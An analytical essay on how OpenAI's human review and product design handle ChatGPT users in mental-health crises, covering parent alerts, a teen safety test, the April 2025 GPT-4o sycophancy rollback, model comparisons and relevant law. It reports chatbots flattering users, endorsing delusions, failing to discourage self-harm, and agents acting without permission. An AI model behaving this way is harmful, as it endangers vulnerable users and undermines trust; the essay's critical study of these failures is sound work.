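OpenAI's wording on contacting the police became firmer. In August 2025, it wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if it involved an imminent threat. In April 2026, it wrote that "we notify law enforcement" when a risk is imminent and credible. The newer wording leaves OpenAI less room to identify such a risk and not report it, but reviewers still decide what counts as credible. OpenAI has explained its caution by saying that an unexpected police visit can itself be distressing.

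For self-harm, OpenAI chose to contact people close to the user rather than the police. Teenagers are a partial exception. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors* reported in September 2025 that the company might also contact the authorities about a child.

Trained staff check a flagged ChatGPT conversation before an alert goes to a parent (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*).

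This check protects teenagers from false alarms. A girl writing a sad short story would not want her father to get a text suggesting she may be suicidal, and a boy who is afraid of his parents could be worse off after an alert. Parents cannot read the conversation, so they cannot easily recognise a mistake. The reviewer has to judge correctly, but each minute spent on the review delays the alert.

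All of these routes also depend on the user or family having set them up beforehand. OpenAI has nobody to notify if an adult has not named a trusted contact or a teenager's account is not linked to a parent's.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, tested the parent alerts in 2026. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for children.

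The testers posed as teenagers in crisis, with problems including self-harm, suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. They set up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. None produced an alert, although testers spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. In total, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts (Tech Times, 2026, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*).

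Because many prompts can belong to one conversation, and not every message about a sensitive subject should alert a parent, two alerts from 450 prompts does not mean 448 failures. The new accounts are better evidence, because testers discussed danger explicitly on them and a parent would reasonably have expected to hear about it.

OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Tom Siegel, who led the research, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

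The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many accounts "several" means. If 13 accounts were working properly and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such conversations is probably below about 21% (the upper limit with 95% confidence), which would be damning. If only four were working, the rate could be as high as 53%. That would still be poor for a feature meant for emergencies, but the lack of alerts could much more easily be due to bad luck.

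Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on the account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI's objection could also explain this pattern, because accounts with weeks of history had had more time to finish linking. To separate the two explanations, testers could link a set of new accounts, leave them unused for two weeks and then start the conversations about suicide. If the alerts still didn't arrive, slow linking could not be the cause.

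Even then, outsiders would not know which step had failed. The software may not have flagged the conversations, they may have waited in a queue, or a reviewer may have read them and decided against an alert. A reviewer who looks at the user's earlier behaviour might doubt a new account that starts with a crisis. That doubt would be sensible for a tester's account, but it would be disastrous for a teenager who had signed up because there was nobody else to talk to.

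An earlier Common Sense Media assessment did receive alerts about suicide and self-harm, but they frequently arrived more than 24 hours later.

The chatbot's own answers were mixed. ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and Siegel said that its answers in a crisis had become shorter and better in substance. But it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. OpenAI countered that its much larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information for users under 18 during the same period. Both findings can be true, because ChatGPT could have shown more hotline numbers overall and still left them out in many of the cases where they mattered.

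The testers also registered some accounts as adults and repeatedly told ChatGPT that they were 13. Over many days, none of these accounts switched to the version for teenagers. OpenAI says that its age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. In the meantime it applies some extra protections, though these are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

Common Sense Media's institute takes money from philanthropists and from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it controls its own findings. A bigger limitation is that the testers decided for themselves when a crisis referral was necessary, a judgement on which even clinicians often differ. The finding about missing alerts is less open to that criticism because whether a parent received a message is a matter of fact.

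In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who trust the announcements will expect the chatbot to "tell you if your kid is in trouble". A parent who believes this may pay less attention to other signs, so a system that rarely sends alerts could be worse than having no alert system.

### Five kinds of failure

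Review can fail at five points, and hiring more reviewers would fix only some of them.

| Failure | Examples | Would more reviewers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not searched for | Signs of distress in early 2025; ChatGPT's constant agreement with Brooks | No, someone first has to decide to look |
| Not flagged | Self-harm content that classifiers rated as less serious than it was | Hardly, since reviewers depend on flags |
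| Not read | Raine's messages, if the complaint is correct | Yes, if the company also sends them such cases |
| Read but not acted on | Van Rootselaar's banned account; Brooks's reports to support | Only with different criteria, training or authority |
| Acted on too late | Parent alerts that took more than a day | Yes, if the delay comes from a queue |

Some failures could fit more than one row. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's later account too late, and then reported it to the police. It did not explain in its letter whether the software ever flagged her messages on that account. The teenagers' missing alerts could fit any row except the first.

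Tumbler Ridge is the strongest evidence that review is not mainly a staffing problem. The software flagged the account, people read it, and some of them wanted to call the police. Another hundred reviewers would not have changed the result unless one of them had the authority to contact the police. OpenAI could let its threat specialists do so directly and have senior staff examine the decision afterwards. The police would then receive more mistaken reports, but a leader worried about the company's reputation could no longer block a justified one.

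Even fast review may not prevent a death. On 25 April 2025, Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. Nolan reports that the chatbot seemed to encourage him at first, but then its safety filters activated and it urged him to get help. His father called the police that day, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation, and officers shot Taylor dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife. A reviewer who read the chat within an hour might still have been too late. The usual response to a threat of violence is also to call the police, and Taylor had planned for that.

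### Why cases cannot give rates

These cases show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often. The public hears about a conversation when someone dies, sues or talks to a journalist, and those conversations are a tiny and unusual part of the total. Successful reviews are much harder to see, because if a parent receives an alert and finds their son a doctor, neither the family nor OpenAI is likely to publish the story.

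In October 2025, Nolan cited an estimate of at least 17 reported delusional spirals linked to chatbots, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. A month later, the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. The difference between these counts reflects definitions and reporters' work at least as much as any change in the danger.

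Lawsuits also skew the evidence. They can force a company to reveal records it would never have published, which is how the public learned what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other. But families are more likely to sue when the chat logs survive and look terrible, so the best-documented cases may also be the most extreme.

To calculate how often review fails, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those conversations human reviewers read, how many they escalated and what happened to the users afterwards. OpenAI could publish the first three numbers without identifying anyone. In her February letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary listed transparency about reports to the police among the subjects the company would keep working on.

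## Comparisons before and after product changes: can review replace safety design?

Case reports show where review failed, but not whether a better-designed chatbot would have left reviewers with less to catch. Comparing the product before and after a change can help answer that. The comparison is weaker when a company changes several things at once or when the only figures come from its own tests. Both problems are common at OpenAI, and the best-documented change made ChatGPT worse.

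### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into them, according to a November 2025 New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

ChatGPT's default model was then GPT-4o, and 500 million people used the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. To prepare an update, the company's engineers made many versions, kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and compared them in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

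OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, a step it calls a "vibe check". The model behaviour team felt something was wrong with HH, which tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The company released it anyway, on 24 and 25 April.

Users complained immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

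That version, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the most extreme flattery, but the default model used by hundreds of millions of people was still flattering, in a milder form, until GPT-5 arrived in August.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the chatbot's flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

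### Why the testers did not prevail

OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of what the testers reported. The company wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the model behaviour team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the concern never became a formal finding. In that case, staff had identified the fault before release, but the approval process had no way to take it into account.

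The testers also had no measurement to support them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI did not test for it before releases. The tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse. Managers therefore had to weigh good scores against the testers' feeling that the model was "slightly off". They chose the scores, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

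An A/B test is normally better evidence than a few people's impressions, but this one measured whether users liked the new version, and people like being flattered. It would also have been poor at detecting rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 70 people in a test with 100,000 users. If the update made half of them worse, those 35 people would barely affect the average, and some might be among the update's most enthusiastic users.

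After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase with volunteers.

The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

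The episode is good evidence for the value of human judgement before release. A small team noticed a fault that would later reach hundreds of millions of people, and did so without reading anyone's private chats.

### What later changes achieved

OpenAI has made several changes since then to how ChatGPT responds to people in danger. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Change | Published result | Who measured it | Outside confirmation |
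|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default (August 2025) | More than 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies | OpenAI | Yes, from several university teams |
| Reminders to take a break (by August 2025) | None | – | No |
| Sensitive chats go to safer models (by October 2025) | None separate from other changes | OpenAI, as part of a package | No |
| Stricter settings for teenagers | More hotline information for under-18s, with no rate given | OpenAI | Mixed results from Common Sense Media |
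| Safety summaries (May 2026) | 39% and 52% improvements in safe answers across conversations | OpenAI | No |

The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 has the best evidence. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT through its website, as ordinary people use it. Research assistants pasted in messages from another model, which played a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific ideas. They did this for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios, then graded every reply. After weighting by severity, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour (including flattery, harmful advice and support for delusions) as GPT-5. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per reply, and the graders agreed with each other only moderately.

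*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages, and GPT-5.1 judged the model's next reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Inappropriate closeness, such as romantic affection | 36.0% | 11.1% |
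| Sycophancy | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | 6.7% | Below 1% |

These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose harmful excerpts. The study covered only 18 people, so the results may also reflect their particular problems. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, although it found delusional behaviour in 64.1% of replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

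GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o in a third comparison, by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford in October 2025. We can reasonably conclude that changing the model reduced these faults substantially, and that many remain.

The effect of routing is much harder to isolate. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It cited tests in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. By late October, OpenAI was moving sensitive chats to safer models, but it had also retrained the default model and expanded access to hotlines. The company reported a 65% to 80% fall in poor answers, but that figure cannot show how much routing contributed.

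Outsiders cannot easily find out either, because the router works inside the product and, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, researchers have no automated way to test it at scale. Moore and colleagues give some reason to doubt that extra reasoning makes replies safer. When they had GPT-5.4 reason more before answering, its rate of delusional replies fell by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alibaba's Qwen sometimes produced reasoning that justified a bad answer, for example by treating a conversation about a conscious AI as only a story. Routing could still help if the second model had better safety training.

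OpenAI has not published any measured effect of its break reminders. A study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives the idea some support. The study followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. But this may be because lonely or distressed people use it more, and a reminder won't help them if they dismiss it. OpenAI could find out whether reminders work by showing them in a random half of long sessions and comparing what happens next.

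Age limits work only if ChatGPT identifies which users are young, which it failed to do in Common Sense Media's test. OpenAI has not published a comparison of teenagers' outcomes before and after it introduced the stricter settings.

The most detailed figures are for safety summaries, short notes about danger signs that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to another. On difficult test cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI measured a 52% improvement in safe answers for danger to others and a 39% improvement for suicide and self-harm. Related training for long single conversations improved safe answers by 16% and 50% respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting points, so these relative figures do not show how many unsafe answers remain.

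The company also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, which gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary mistakenly recorded a novelist's plot as her own plan, ChatGPT might treat her next few innocent questions as warning signs. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so the feature does not seem to make ChatGPT noticeably worse for most people. The feature covers suicide, self-harm and violence, but not delusions.

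### Safeguards in long conversations

Outsiders have also noticed the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, praised GPT-5's advice but said the model could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

By October the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. But Moore and colleagues found that when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once it also received the preceding 350 messages.

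The two results are compatible because a model can be good at withholding instructions and still fail to say anything that might help. OpenAI's test conversations contained requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, so a refusal was enough to pass. Moore and colleagues looked for an answer that argued against self-harm.

Safeguards are weak in long conversations, which are also the hardest for human reviewers, so neither can be relied on to make up for the other.

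### The argument for putting design first

The argument that review cannot replace safety design has four premises:

1. Much of the harm happens during the conversation, before a reviewer could read it.
2. Reviewers see only what software or users flag.
3. There are too few reviewers to read everything that deserves attention.
4. A design change reaches every user.

The point about timing clearly holds for someone who asks for help at midnight and acts on the answer, but it is weaker for harm that develops slowly. Allan Brooks's delusion lasted about three weeks, and OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the shooting. In either case, a reviewer could have made a good decision in time.

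Companies also learn about problems from sources other than flags. The emails to Altman in March 2025 alerted OpenAI's leaders before its investigators were searching for psychological distress. But many of the senders were delighted with ChatGPT, so someone had to recognise their enthusiasm as a warning. The company released HH a few weeks later, which suggests that it had heard about the problem without understanding it.

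OpenAI has few reviewers because of how it chooses to spend its money, and it could hire more. I think review still couldn't replace safety design, because even ten times as many reviewers would see a conversation only after the chatbot had answered, and would miss most of what nobody flagged.

Retraining does reach every user, because it changes the answers everyone gets. But routing, safety summaries and age limits work only when software detects the danger or the user's age. If a classifier misses a fifth of people in crisis, routing and the reviewers will both miss them. A design mistake also reaches every user, as HH did.

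As a rough illustration, suppose 10% of the estimated 1.8 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent get a poor answer. Retraining that halves that share would give 90,000 more people a week a good answer when they ask. To find 90,000 people with poor answers by reading these users' conversations at random, reviewers would have to read 900,000 of them. At ten minutes each, that would take about 5,000 reviewers, who would find those people only after they had received the poor answers.

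The argument therefore shows that review cannot replace a well-designed chatbot, but not that a company can manage without reviewers.

### What design cannot do alone

Designers learn much of what they need to fix by reading conversations that went wrong. OpenAI uses real conversations to find where risks emerge, and writes detailed guides to good and bad answers. Outside clinicians check the guides, and the company then retrains the model and measures again. Without people who read difficult cases, the guides would cover only the dangers their writers had imagined. OpenAI similarly concluded after the GPT-4o episode that its "evals won't catch everything."

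Some situations also need a person who can act outside the chat. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then claimed, while still typing, to be in an ambulance and finally at the hospital. GPT-5 responded positively throughout and could not check whether any of this was true. A reviewer could have questioned the story or contacted someone.

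New models can bring back old faults or introduce new ones. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of Moore and colleagues' tests, and its successor, GPT-4o, did so in about 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October 2025 model on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version.

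*Beyond Simulations* (2026), an outside study evaluating the mental health chatbot Ash, found a much larger setback. On its suicide and self-harm test, GPT-5 gave harmful answers in 12% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 29%. OpenAI's early live measurements showed no clear change on self-harm between the October model and GPT-5.1 Instant, but they were too imprecise to rule one out. The outside test also used its own prompts, so its rates do not apply to ordinary chats.

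A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared results, two months apart, from the same version of GPT-5 offered to software developers. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The timing fits OpenAI's update of 3 October, and if the update caused the change, the results are independent evidence that it worked. But a safety test that is out of date within two months is a poor guarantee, so companies need people watching live use after every change.

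### Robinson's objection to trial and error

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thinks the company relies too much on learning from failure. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's framework for severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

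OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's argument that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe.

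OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He also promised better security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. Some recent evidence supported his reply, as OpenAI had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that failed its safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

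Pusateri's reply does not answer the point about periodic failures. If a company discovers a type of fault only through use, some users must experience it first. Robinson's main examples concern AI agents that acted without permission, but his argument also applies to conversations with distressed people.

Planes are safe partly because engineers test them thoroughly before they carry passengers, and partly because investigators study each accident and manufacturers change the design. An AI company that followed aviation's example would need more testing before release and better investigation afterwards. It could also release updates to volunteers first, so that fewer people would encounter an unexpected fault.

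The GPT-4o update supports Robinson in a slightly different way. OpenAI's own staff had noticed the flattery before the update reached 500 million users. More cautious rules about who could stop a release would have helped more than another round of trial and error.

### Should OpenAI hire more reviewers?

OpenAI can evidently find large sums for review when it considers the matter urgent, which weakens the objection that more reviewers would cost too much. Bot Mutiny also reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review records of what its AI agents had done. A year of that spending would pay for about 1,750 full-time reviewers at the $50 an hour that Project Lily's raters earn, though the agent review may be temporary and much of its cost may be computing.

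Privacy matters more, and the effect on it depends on what the new staff do. If they read the existing queue faster, no additional users lose their privacy, and people in danger get a decision sooner. If the company lowers its flagging threshold, strangers will see many more harmless conversations. Some users might then stop confiding in ChatGPT, including people who have told nobody else.

The effect on workers depends on the same choice. Adding reviewers shortens each person's shifts with disturbing material and allows more time for each decision if the number of conversations stays the same. If the queue grows as well, more people do work that may harm them, and the health surveys do not establish a safe limit for exposure.

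Hiring reviewers therefore makes most sense where delay is the problem, or where a case needs careful investigation, such as a possible attack. For most conversations about suicide, better answers from the model would help more users and expose fewer workers to distressing material.

### What the law requires

Current law mostly regulates what a chatbot does and what a company must report. It rarely requires a person to read a private conversation.

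| Law | Duties on design | Duties on human review |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | None | Companies must report material they know about, but need not search for it |
| New York's law on AI companions (November 2025) | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; regularly remind them that the chatbot is not human | None |
| California's law on companion chatbots (January 2026) | Have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide; refer users to crisis services; remind known minors to take a break every three hours | None |
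| EU Digital Services Act, for very large services | Assess and reduce serious risks, for example by changing the design | No minimum number of reviewers, though more moderation resources are another way to reduce risk |

Federal law requires companies to report apparent child exploitation material once they know of it, but expressly does not require them to monitor their users. The law is therefore narrower than The New York Times suggests when it describes OpenAI's search for such material as a legal requirement. Nor does the law require a person to check the material before the company reports it.

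The two state laws do not make clear whether a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT counts as a companion. California's law requires break reminders, but OpenAI has published no evidence that they help. From July 2027, the law will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which should give outsiders at least one regularly published figure.

The European duties start four months after a service's designation, so they should apply to ChatGPT's search function from around the end of 2026. The Act also requires online platforms to involve qualified staff in deciding users' complaints, instead of leaving this to software. That protects users who believe they were banned by mistake, but it does not oblige anyone to look for users in danger.

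American courts may set stricter design duties than these laws do. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. If judges or juries decide that excessive flattery or weak safeguards made the product defective, companies will have to pay for design failures even where no law requires a specific safeguard.
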